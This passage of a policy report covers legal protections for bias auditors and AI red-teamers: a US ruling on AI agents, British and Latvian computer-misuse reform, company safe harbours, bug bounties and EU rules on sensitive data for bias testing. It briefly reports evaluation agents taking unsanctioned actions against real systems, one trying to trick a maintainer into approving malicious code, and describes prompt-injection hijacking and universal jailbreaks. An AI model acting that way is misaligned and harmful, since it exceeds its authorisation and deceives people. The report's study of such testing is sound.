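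An audit with thousands of paired profiles needs software to fill in the forms, and increasingly that software is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The Ninth Circuit issued its first ruling on such agents under the Act on 4 August 2026. It vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won in March against Perplexity, whose Comet browser can act for its users on Amazon's site. According to *Policy Pulse*, the judges treated the agent as "a tool, not a person" and thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its servers, because a user who directs an agent is the one who accesses the site.

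Researchers who automate their tests are therefore responsible for what they direct their software to do, much as if they had done it by hand. Using an agent to open a false account should be no more criminal than opening one manually. A researcher who has no right to enter a system gains none by sending an agent, and cannot expect the toolmaker to be held responsible instead. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, covered only the federal Act and its Californian counterpart, and left Amazon's contract and tort claims open.

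The reasoning fits less well when an agent does something its user did not ask for. In late July 2026, agents in cyber evaluations run by the UK's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions against real systems in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to trick an open-source project's maintainer into approving malicious code. The American statute punishes only intentional access, which should help a researcher whose agent unexpectedly goes beyond its instructions. That argument would be weaker for a researcher who had seen the agent do this before and ran it again.

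### Why Britain has no research defence

The British offence grew out of a failed prosecution. In the mid-1980s Robert Schifreen and Steve Gold got into Prestel, an online service run by BT, and reached the Duke of Edinburgh's message box. Prosecutors charged them under a forgery statute, but the House of Lords upheld their acquittal on appeal because the statute did not cover their conduct. Parliament then passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (Raywood, 2019, *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums*).

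Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The prosecution does not have to prove damage, theft or a bad motive, and a good motive is no defence. Parliament passed the Act to close a legal gap that had let two hackers go free, at a time when few people made a living by finding flaws in other people's systems.

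Katharina Sommer of NCC Group, a British security company, told Raywood that anyone who accesses a computer without the owner's permission is breaking the law. Her example was investigating a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, because nobody will ask the criminals for permission to probe their servers. Daniel Cuthbert, a security specialist, gave money to a charity website for tsunami victims, came to suspect it was fraudulent, and probed it. He was convicted under the Act, although the site was genuine and he had done it no damage.

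A bias tester has to work out whether the owner has consented. In 1999 the House of Lords decided that an employee cleared to open some customers' accounts had no authority to open others. That decision resembles the rule in Van Buren, but it does not settle whether an employer that invites applications has consented to fictitious ones. The invitation is probably consent to use the form, but a prosecutor could still argue that a term requiring true information limits that consent. Researchers in Britain have no ruling like Judge Bates's to cite in response.

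British researchers get only informal reassurance, while American researchers can show an insurer or employer a written policy. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, one researcher told a senior police officer about having accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because the Crown Prosecution Service would take the public interest into account.

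### The reform promised in May 2026

Campaigners have been asking Parliament for years to add a research defence to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The Home Office's consultation, *Review of the Computer Misuse Act 1990* (2023), named police forces, domain-name registrars and hosting companies as the groups likely to be interested. Supporters of a defence have since proposed amendments to three bills and withdrawn them, according to *Latest News* from the CyberUp Campaign, the industry campaign for reform.

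The government changed its position on 3 December 2025, when Security Minister Dan Jarvis promised a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities (Computing, *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*, 2025). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which sets out the government's planned laws, placed the reform in a National Security Bill. The same bill would create orders to control the behaviour of cyber criminals and give police new powers to search people (Computer Weekly, *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*).

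About a week later, The Record published terms that it had heard from several unnamed people briefed on the plans:

- The defence would apply only to scanning internet-facing systems, which means checking from outside for known weaknesses.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability.
- They would have to do the testing in person and could not direct others to do it.
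- They would have to be British nationals accredited through the UK Cyber Security Council, which awards chartered status to security professionals.

Officials told these sources that around 300 people hold the accreditation. The government counts nearly 70,000 people employed in the sector (*Policy Pulse* gives 69,600), so the defence would cover about 0.4% of them. The 300 are those who would qualify today, and the number would rise as more people gained accreditation, because it is not a legal cap. The percentage is also a rough guide to the rule's effect, because many people in the sector never probe anyone else's systems, while the hobbyists and academics who do may not appear in the total.

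It is less clear how the defence would treat AI tools. *Policy Pulse* reports that it would exclude research done with AI agents, while The Record reports only that the proposals do not address them. A duty to test in person could well rule out agents, but that is an inference from another term. In its statement to The Record, the Home Office did not confirm any of the terms. It said that the bill would "balance supporting legitimate research with protecting national security" and that it was still refining its proposal.

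### The government's reasons and the critics'

The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give malicious actors legal cover. The concern is reasonable, because an intruder caught inside a company's network could claim to have been about to report the flaw, and prosecutors would have to deal with that claim in every case. Each reported term of the defence makes the claim easier to check. A court can look up whether the defendant was accredited, and if the defence ends when the flaw is found, the court doesn't have to decide how much further a well-meaning researcher would have gone.

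Critics accept the need for safeguards but say these would exclude most useful work. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already scan the internet continuously from outside British jurisdiction. System owners routinely want proof that a vulnerability is real before they act, and a researcher who had to stop at the first sign of one could not provide it. The duty to test in person conflicts with how security companies work, where senior staff supervise juniors and automated tools.

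Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, praised officials for engaging with researchers but objected to any defence tied to jobs or certificates. She said such a defence would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Two people could run the same scan on the same server, and only the one without a certificate would commit a crime. Other critics called accreditation a "pay to play" model that could shut out academics, hobbyists, staff of small companies and bug-bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards.

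Some of The Record's sources suspected the reform was mainly meant to reduce the government's own legal exposure. They described meetings where officials acknowledged that the Act constrained the police and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. The Centre replied that its activities comply with the law.

The industry also says that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and that none of them has reported difficulty in prosecuting cyber criminals. This is relevant to the government's main worry, but it would be stronger evidence if it came from those countries' prosecutors. The American example also needs qualifying, because protection for researchers there rests largely on a charging policy that does not bind courts.

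Other designs would meet part of the government's concern without a register of approved people. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes a defence proposed by CyberUp that has four tests. The benefits of the work must outweigh the harms, and the researcher must take reasonable steps to reduce risk, act with honest intent and be competent. Judges and juries would apply these tests case by case, so researchers would be less certain of the outcome in advance than under a list of accredited researchers.

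Portugal's conditions are more concrete. Under a 2025 decree, researchers acting in good faith may look only for vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They may not install malware or flood a system with traffic, and they must delete any data within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed. A court can check most of these conditions from records, and they apply to anyone.

Either kind of defence protects a defendant only from conviction, so the police can still investigate and the researcher may still need a lawyer. Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police came to his door after somebody wrongly linked his research to WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware attack.

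### Where the bill stands

The Home Office introduced a National Security (State Threats) Bill on 9 June 2026, but it appears to be separate from the bill promised to reform computer-misuse law. The Home Office's *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations* (2026) presents the June bill as a measure against groups working for foreign states. After a Lords debate in July, the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the National Security Bill containing the reform as "forthcoming".

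Some peers have meanwhile proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services. Amendment 164 would require the government to report within twelve months on whether researchers need a defence, and to consider other countries' approaches, but it would not create the defence. The Lords committee had not reached the amendment by 3 September and had one sitting left, according to *Policy Pulse*. The bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, with a major vote due on 24 November, according to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

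### Latvia's draft

Latvia is considering a third design, with no list of approved people and no test of good faith. On 29 July 2026 its Ministry of Defence opened a consultation on amending the National Cyber Security Law. The draft would let anyone access data on the systems of essential services and critical infrastructure "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery". Researchers could do only what was needed to identify, verify and report a flaw, and could not place a disproportionate burden on the system or endanger its security, data or operation. Organisations that received a report would have to fix the problem and tell the national cyber authority.

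The draft is more generous than the reported British terms about who may test, and it lets researchers verify that a flaw exists but not exploit it to measure its impact. According to *Policy Pulse*, the draft's weakness is that protection depends partly on what happens to the system. A careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile server crashed. In its explanatory note, the ministry tells researchers to act only if they are certain that the action is safe, which is hard to know about a system someone else runs.

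The ministry has a reason to put that risk on the researcher, since the hospital or power company did not ask for the test. *Policy Pulse* suggests adding intent to the rule and presuming bad faith when a test has harmful effects, unless the researcher can show otherwise. Researchers would still bear the burden of proof when something broke, but careful ones would have a way to meet it.

The draft also leaves the criminal code unchanged. According to the explanatory note, access within the rules would not be the "arbitrary access" that the code punishes, but the note does not bind prosecutors or courts. In June, Latvian police opened criminal proceedings against Elvis Strazdiņš, a security expert who had publicly analysed a breach at Latvijas Valsts meži, the state forestry company. The consultation closed on 28 August.

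### One bias audit under each set of rules

Suppose a university researcher repeats Wilson and Mislove's plan on a large hiring site. An AI agent registers a thousand pairs of fictitious job seekers through the public sign-up page, against the site's terms, and records how the site ranks them for a fictitious vacancy. The rankings show a gap between ethnic groups. To find out whether the gap also affects real applicants, the researcher considers using a flaw in the login system to open a real employer's ranked list.

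| Question | United States, federal law | Britain now | Britain, reported reform | Latvia's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has research protection? | Anyone doing good-faith security research, by policy | Nobody | About 300 accredited British nationals at present | Anyone who meets the conditions |
| Fictitious profiles | Probably no crime under Sandvig, and the policy advises against charges | Depends on whether the site's owner consented | Unchanged, because the defence covers only scanning | Not covered, because the purpose is not to find a vulnerability |
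| Use of an AI agent | The researcher's own access, in the Ninth Circuit | Depends on the same consent | Doubtful even for security scans | No specific rule reported |
| Opening the real list through the flaw | Probably a crime, and the policy does not cover a bias purpose | Probably a crime | Probably a crime, and outside the defence | Outside the permission |

The researcher is safest in the United States, at least while registering the profiles, but the protection for research contributes little to that safety. Judge Bates interpreted the offence narrowly for everyone, so the researcher did not have to show that bias testing counted as security work.

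Neither the reported British defence nor the Latvian draft would cover the fictitious profiles. The British defence would not help even an accredited professional, because registering a false job seeker is not scanning. Britain could protect this part of the audit by stating in the Act that giving false details on a form open to the public does not by itself make access unauthorised. The government's worry about giving intruders legal cover would hardly apply, since breaking through a login would remain a crime. Reading the real list is harder to defend, because it contains the records of applicants who never agreed to take part. The researcher would need the cooperation of the site or the employer, which none of these rules would require either to give.

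## Company promises not to punish independent testers

Since 2024, researchers have asked AI developers to promise not to suspend or sue good-faith testers, because no exemption can reopen an account that a company has closed. The developers have mostly responded with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Bounties cover security flaws fairly well, but they usually exclude biased and other harmful answers, or accept reports of them only from testers the company has approved.

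### Suspended accounts and the open letter

The best-documented suspensions are Midjourney's bans on the artist Reid Southen. Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 that includes Southen, report that Midjourney gave him no warning or reason. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses and gave no refunds, so losing accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars. The group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had also suspended accounts for public-interest research, but it withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check those cases. It also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

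The safe harbor proposers' evidence of wider fear came from informal conversations with colleagues. Some researchers shared their findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish. The accounts came from people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they missed anyone who had given up. The proposers were also campaigning for a change when they collected these accounts. In a talk called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, one of them said that researchers without connections to the leading companies also worried about their chances of getting jobs there.

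The group published its paper in March 2024 with an open letter to AI companies signed by hundreds of researchers, practitioners and advocates. The group modelled its request on a proposal by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, to protect people who study social media. Platforms had responded to such research with suspensions and cease-and-desist letters, and the group feared that AI companies would do the same. The letter asked for a legal safe harbour and a technical one.

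### The promise not to sue

Longpre and colleagues drafted the wording of the legal safe harbour, which would protect anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure policy, the rules on how outsiders may test its systems and report flaws. The company would make no claim under Section 1201, treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waive any of its terms that forbid the work. Researchers would have to test only the systems listed, report flaws promptly and stop if they came across other people's data.

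The promise would cover testing for any AI behaviour that the company's own usage policy forbids. Testing a chatbot for ranking applicants by ethnicity would therefore be covered, even if nobody could use that flaw to break into a system.

Researchers would not need approval in advance. If the company sued, the researcher would cite the promise and show the court that the work had followed the rules. The drafters' most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, because a company embarrassed by a finding could otherwise decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith. OpenAI made such an accusation when it asked a court to dismiss *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

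### The promise to keep accounts open

A company has to respond to forbidden prompts as they arrive, while a court can take months to examine what a researcher did. If the company promises to protect researchers' accounts, someone therefore has to decide who is a researcher. Longpre and colleagues discuss several ways to make that decision.

The company can decide which researchers qualify by reviewing applications, as it does in a researcher access programme. The group had the strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped applicants, and that people without connections might never get an answer. If companies keep this role, the group wants them to publish their criteria, reply by a deadline and give reasons for their decisions.

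Alternatively, the company would issue account keys to trusted universities and non-profits, each of which would choose its own researchers and answer for any misuse traced to its keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's user data. The group suggested starting with partners of the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot that shares computing and other resources with researchers.

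The third option is to let researchers appeal a suspension. Researchers would register their names, affiliations, account keys, dates and the sensitive topics they planned to test. When monitoring flagged an account, the company would look for a matching registration and could suspend the account if it found none. If it found one, it would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, whether the forbidden prompts fitted the registered project, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure policy. A researcher suspended despite registering could appeal, ideally to reviewers outside the company.

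| Who decides | How favouritism could enter | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Company, before testing | It can reject critics or ignore strangers | An approved tester could go beyond the agreed project |
| University | Its own staff and students get in more easily than outsiders | It may know its researchers but not see what they type |
| Non-profit | The company may leave out organisations that criticise it | A small organisation may lack the staff to check its testers |
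| Appeal after suspension | Company staff may end up judging their own decision | An attacker could register a harmless project as cover |

The appeal route would suit a university laboratory better than it would suit Southen. The paper lists him without an institution, so he might have failed the first check, even though his case helped prompt the proposal. Registration could also undermine some audits. A hiring-software vendor that knows which account is testing for racial bias, and when, can make sure that account gets fair results.

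For low-risk tests such as the CV test, a company could avoid most of this difficulty by promising not to suspend anyone's account for such prompts.

### Company rules in 2024 and since

The 2024 paper compared the policies of seven developers. None offered comprehensive protection, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. OpenAI came closest. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", but did not make clear what that phrase covers. Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks if researchers reported what they found, but made no explicit promise not to sue. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and kept the final decision on whether researchers had acted in good faith. The paper found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

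Several of these companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal arguing that few had kept this promise and that Congress should create a legal safe harbour.

OpenAI (2026) has since extended its rewards to risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities, launching a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. The main category covers AI agents. For example, a tester might show that text planted on a web page can hijack a user's agent and make it leak private data. The attack must work at least half the time. The programme also covers ways of evading account bans, which helps OpenAI but not researchers who have been banned for testing.

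OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, as well as general ways round the content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers must apply to join. Bias is not a listed flaw, but OpenAI may reward an unlisted one if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A two-point gap between Black-coded and White-coded names that is visible only across thousands of CVs would probably fail the second condition, because no single correction would remove it.

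A bounty's scope determines what the company pays for, not what it permits. The March announcement doesn't repeat or withdraw OpenAI's 2024 promise on academic safety research, so a bias tester would be wise to ask which of the two applies before starting.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) protects people who look for technical weaknesses in its websites and applications, and doesn't require them to get approval first. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and responses. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address, but its promise not to sue applies to research that follows the policy. A researcher who reports discriminatory answers therefore doesn't have the same protection. Anthropic presumes good faith in people who keep to its guidelines, but reserves the final decision for itself.

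Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new "universal" jailbreak, a technique that works across many different questions. The programme focuses mainly on answers about biological threats. Testers apply first and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and those accepted get free access to a version of the model set aside for this work. This arrangement gives them the account protection that the 2024 letter asked for, but Anthropic chooses the testers and the subject, and the protection does not cover testing for discrimination.

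Google also handles harmful content separately from its security programme. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google's defines four kinds of prompt attack, accepts only three, and sends content violations to other channels.

Meta's 2024 safe harbour covered privacy and security problems in its Llama 2 model, such as extracting training data. Researchers could download the model and test it for bias without an account that Meta could suspend. The licence still gave Meta some power over them, because users lost the right to use the model if they used its outputs in intellectual-property litigation.

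### HackerOne's framework, clause by clause

Companies can adopt a standard promise instead of drafting their own. HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January, to go with the "Gold Standard" text it has offered for ordinary security research since 2022. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) reports the reason given by Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer. She said the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy had reassured security researchers, but "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

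HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith research more broadly than the Department does. It drops the word "solely" and covers testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Testing a hiring chatbot that marks down certain names would fit if its owner didn't intend that result, and a researcher could call it a flaw even if the owner did. As in the security definition, the work must avoid harm, and the researcher must use the findings mainly to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. That last condition leaves some doubt about whether the definition covers a study designed mainly to help rejected applicants sue. HackerOne's examples of bad faith include holding back findings until the company pays, taking sensitive data and copying a system to build a competitor.

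The next clause waives the company's terms of service and usage policy "on a limited basis", where they would interfere with the research. A tester who gets the chatbot to state an ethnic preference would not be breaking a contract with the company, but could not rely on the waiver for unrelated use of the same account.

The company also promises not to sue the researcher or report them to anyone for the research, including for bypassing technical measures that protect the AI system. This removes the risk that the company will bring a Section 1201 claim, which the Copyright Office had thought weak but could not rule out. The promise not to report may matter more in Britain, where a researcher has no statutory defence if a complaint leads to a prosecution.

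If someone else sues a researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information. The company does not promise to pay for a lawyer, but its statement would help a researcher accused of acting without permission.

The statement applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls, which is a serious limit in hiring. An employer may run a chatbot bought from a software vendor that built it on another company's model. If only the employer adopts the statement, the vendor and the model developer can still enforce their own terms, so a researcher might need promises from all three companies to test one chatbot.

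The statement provides a legal safe harbour but not a technical one, because it makes no commitment about account suspensions or rate limits. Waiving the terms removes the usual ground for a ban, but automatic monitoring may still close a researcher's account before anyone checks whether the waiver applies, and the researcher would have no guaranteed appeal.

Protection also depends on reporting the research to the company "while this program is active". Someone who publishes without reporting is not protected, and someone who finishes a test just before the programme closes may not know whether they are. In its guidance, HackerOne advises companies not to withdraw protection retroactively or decide alone whether research was in good faith. It adds that if the two sides cannot agree, they should look to best practices and standards. The statement itself does not include these points or name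 anyone to settle a dispute.

### Who has adopted it

HackerOne includes the Gold Standard text in new programmes by default, but a company has to select the AI text. Adopting the AI text does not add systems to the programme's list. Companies that do can show a badge on their profile, but neither HackerOne's announcement nor Johnson's report named a company that had adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Johnson's request for comment.

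Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, adopted one text without the other for its vulnerability disclosure programme. The programme's HackerOne record marks the Gold Standard protection as "true" and leaves the AI field empty, and the last full policy text in that record still excluded red-teaming of Anthropic's models. Anthropic closed the programme on 7 May 2026 and sent researchers to a new public bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI takes vulnerability reports through Bugcrowd, a competing platform. So far there is little sign that the developers whose models researchers most want to test have adopted the framework.

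### Misuse, publication and enforcement

Companies worry that malicious users will claim to be researchers. If a company promises not to sue researchers, impostors would still lose protection once a court examined their conduct. That safeguard is less convincing when the company promises not to suspend accounts, because an attacker who keeps access for another week may get what they wanted. Longpre and colleagues accept that a company may have to review exemptions from enforcement in advance, and they concede that the trade-offs need more empirical study. For dangerous content, the case for vetting people first is therefore stronger than the case for a promise open to anyone.

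Another concern is that researchers will publish attacks that still work. The usual 90-day delay before publication gives a software company time to release a patch. A jailbreak may have no equivalent patch, because the weakness can lie in how the company trained the model, so the attack may still work when the delay ends. Anthropic instead forbids testers in its jailbreak programme to disclose even a resolved jailbreak without its consent, so a competitor whose model has the same weakness may never hear of it. Anthropic's policy on ordinary security flaws leaves researchers free to report similar flaws to other companies. A jailbreak programme could also let testers warn other developers privately.

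Sceptics can also say that a company's promise does little to protect researchers if the company can interpret or rewrite it. HackerOne calls a safe-harbour statement "a binding commitment", and a company that has publicly authorised a kind of testing would find it awkward to tell a court that the testing was unauthorised. Anthropic has limited its freedom to rewrite the rules by keeping flaws that researchers have already disclosed under the policy in force at the time. But a promise that applies only when the company decides the researcher acted in good faith gives little protection to researchers whose findings the company dislikes. The draft promise on accounts is weaker, since it commits the company only to "all reasonable efforts". A statute of the kind proposed to Congress would last longer and cover companies that have made no promise.

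### After a tester finds a flaw

Nearly all these promises require the researcher to report the flaw, which can be harder than finding it. If the CV tester shows that a recruiter's chatbot prefers White-coded names, the employer, the vendor and the model developer may all need to know, and each may have its own reporting form and definition of a flaw. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed.

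OpenAI's reporting form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the twelve systems surveyed let people report anonymously, which matters to researchers who fear a ban. Most gave no guidance on sexual images of children, which testers may break the law by keeping, even as evidence. The survey found little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors.

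The team built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, including bias. The person reporting first states whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intentions could exploit the flaw, and whether the report involves child abuse material. If it involves child abuse material, the tool sends the person to the proper authorities and stops the ordinary report. Otherwise, the first two answers determine the questions that follow. A report needs as few as six fields, but it can include details that developers said they lacked, such as the model's version and whether the tester reached it through a website or another company's product.

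FLARE-AI then produces a file that both people and software can read. The reporter can download it and send it privately, or select recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies and flaw databases and send it to them all at once. The CV tester could notify the model developer and a public database with one form, though the employer and a small vendor might still need separate messages. The tool does not store reports centrally by default, which reduces the risk of attackers stealing a list of unfixed flaws.

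FLARE-AI's design addresses the complaint about duplicated forms, but the team has yet to measure whether people report more flaws or companies fix them sooner. In early tests, security researchers filed reports of flaws they had already found, which helped the team remove confusing questions. Most of the organisations consulted were in North America and Europe. Recipients can ignore a report, and FLARE-AI cannot protect the person who sends one. The team still regards safe harbours as essential, because a signed report to a developer may also be evidence that the sender broke the developer's terms.

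## The European rule on using sensitive personal data to test for bias

A company's promise not to sue a bias tester does not exempt the tester from data-protection law. Testing for ethnic bias on real applicants' files requires knowing or guessing each person's ethnic origin, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts both. Since 27 July 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed organisations that develop or use AI to process such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The rule does little for independent researchers, who still depend mainly on applicants' consent and on national exemptions for research.

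### What a missing label hides

Suppose an employer's screening tool wrongly rejected 130 of 1,000 applicants whom recruiters judged qualified after reading every file.

| Group | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Ethnic minority | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

An employer that knows each applicant's group can see that the tool wrongly rejects minority applicants two and a half times as often as majority applicants. An employer without that information sees only the bottom row, an overall error rate of 13%. That rate would be the same if the tool made errors equally often in both groups, or if all 130 wrongly rejected applicants came from the minority. It is consistent with any minority error rate from 0% to 65%.

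Deleting ethnicity from the tool's inputs does not remove the bias, because postcodes, schools and first languages can act as proxies for it. The employer also needs the group labels to check whether a fix has worked. If engineers retrain the tool and the overall error rate falls to 11%, the majority's rate could have fallen to 7.5% while the minority's stayed at 25%.

Guessing each applicant's group from their surname gives some information about the gap. Suppose the guesses put 40 people from each group in the wrong one. If those people are as likely to suffer an error as others in their true group, the measured error rates become 10.75% and 22%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to about 11. But if the tool's decisions depend on surnames, and all 50 wrongly rejected minority applicants have recognisable ones, the measured gap grows to 17.5 points. An employer that has only the guesses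 cannot tell whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

Testing with fictitious profiles requires no sensitive data about real people, but it shows only the effects of what the tester varies. For example, two CVs that differ only in the name will get the same score from a tool that marks down CVs from a postcode where many minority applicants live.

### Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data. These include data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade-union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing means almost anything a person or machine can do with data, including collecting and storing it. Sex and age are not on the list, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply when an employer compares how its tool treats men and women.

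In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition in Article 9 also covers data from which someone can infer a sensitive fact. The case concerned a Lithuanian official's published declaration, which could have revealed sexual orientation through a partner's name. An employer that uses applicants' surnames to estimate their ethnicity is therefore probably processing special-category data.

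Article 9 has ten exceptions, three of which matter most to bias testers. The first is explicit consent, but a job applicant may not feel free to refuse a prospective employer, and the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. The second is for processing that serves a substantial public interest, and the third is for scientific research. Both require an EU or national law that authorises the processing and includes safeguards. The AI Act is now such a law for the public-interest exception.

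### The 2024 rule and its conditions

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, puts most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Recruitment tools are high-risk, so the vendor that builds one must examine its data for bias and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce it. Article 10(5) allowed providers to process special-category data for this purpose, but only "exceptionally" and on six conditions, in addition to their other GDPR duties.

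The processing had to be strictly necessary. The first condition was that the provider show that other data, including synthetic (artificial) and anonymised data, would not be enough. A vendor would therefore have to consider invented CVs before using real ones. Invented CVs reproduce only the patterns their makers know about, so a vendor that suspected an indirect cause of bias, such as postcodes, would have a good argument for using real files. Anonymised files would help if someone had linked each applicant's origin to the tool's decision before removing the identities, but few vendors are likely to have such files.

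Two conditions concerned security. The provider had to use technical means to limit reuse of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. It also had to control and document access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality could see the data.

The fourth condition prohibited the provider from passing the data to other parties or letting them see it. The fifth required the provider to delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, whichever came first. The sixth required a written record of why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

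The ban on sharing and the duty to delete protect applicants, but they make the results harder to check. A vendor that retrains its tool a year later has to justify and assemble a new set of files, and nobody can repeat the first calculation. The vendor can probably keep a table of counts like the one above, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified from it.

Providers apparently could never rely on Article 10(5). It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 with the other duties for high-risk systems, but the EU deleted it six days before that date.

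### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The deletion was part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The regulation moved the rule to a new Article 4a and kept all six conditions. The rule had applied to providers of high-risk systems, and it now also applies to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

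| Who | Hiring example | Covered by the 2024 text | Covered by Article 4a | Duty to look for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Vendor of a CV-screening tool | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Employer that uses the tool | No | Yes | None under Article 4a |
| Provider of another system or model | Developer of the language model inside the tool | No | Yes | None under Article 4a |
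| Deployer of another system or model | Licensing office that scores permit applications with an ordinary AI tool | No | Yes | None under Article 4a |

The vendor can already use the rule, although its duty does not begin until December 2027 (August 2028 for AI built into regulated products). The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals (the reasons given before the articles) that they wanted to let providers prepare.

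Providers and deployers alike may process sensitive data only to deal with biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 4a emphasizes systems whose outputs influence later inputs. One example is a hiring tool that is trained on the careers of the people it selected, because it gets no data on how the applicants it rejected would have done.

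In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a looser test of necessity for the newly covered organisations. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the proposal as allowing them to process sensitive data "to the extent necessary", with safeguards. The adopted text requires strict necessity for all organisations. The two tests differ less than their wording suggests, because an employer must show under either version that synthetic or anonymised data would not work. The strict test probably matters more for how much data an employer can use. An employer that suspects ethnic bias would struggle to justify also collecting applicants' religion and health records, or keeping ten years of files when two would be enough.

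### The argument over how wide to make it

In a joint opinion adopted on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, accepted the extension but wanted tighter limits. The extension was one of their central concerns, according to Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they acknowledged the risks of undetected bias. But because the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive personal data in principle, they asked lawmakers to define the permitted cases clearly to prevent abuse.

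The authorities' concern is understandable because almost any AI system might be biased, so a company could cite bias testing as a reason to collect sensitive data about almost anyone. According to an article on Mondaq, they wanted to allow the processing only where it was strictly necessary and the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious". Article 4a requires strict necessity but only partly adopts the second condition. It lists kinds of harm without setting a minimum severity, so a small but likely effect on fundamental rights seems to qualify.

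The case for covering deployers is that bias can arise after the vendor has finished its work. A vendor may have checked that its tool makes errors equally often for two groups at a pass mark of 60. An employer that raises the mark to 80 could create a gap that the vendor never sees, and only the employer holds the files needed to detect it. The European Parliament and Council accepted this argument. They also cited tools that score applications for public permits and licences, where bias can keep some groups from using public services. Both institutions had backed the extension before their final negotiations but still had to agree on the safeguards, according to another Mondaq article.

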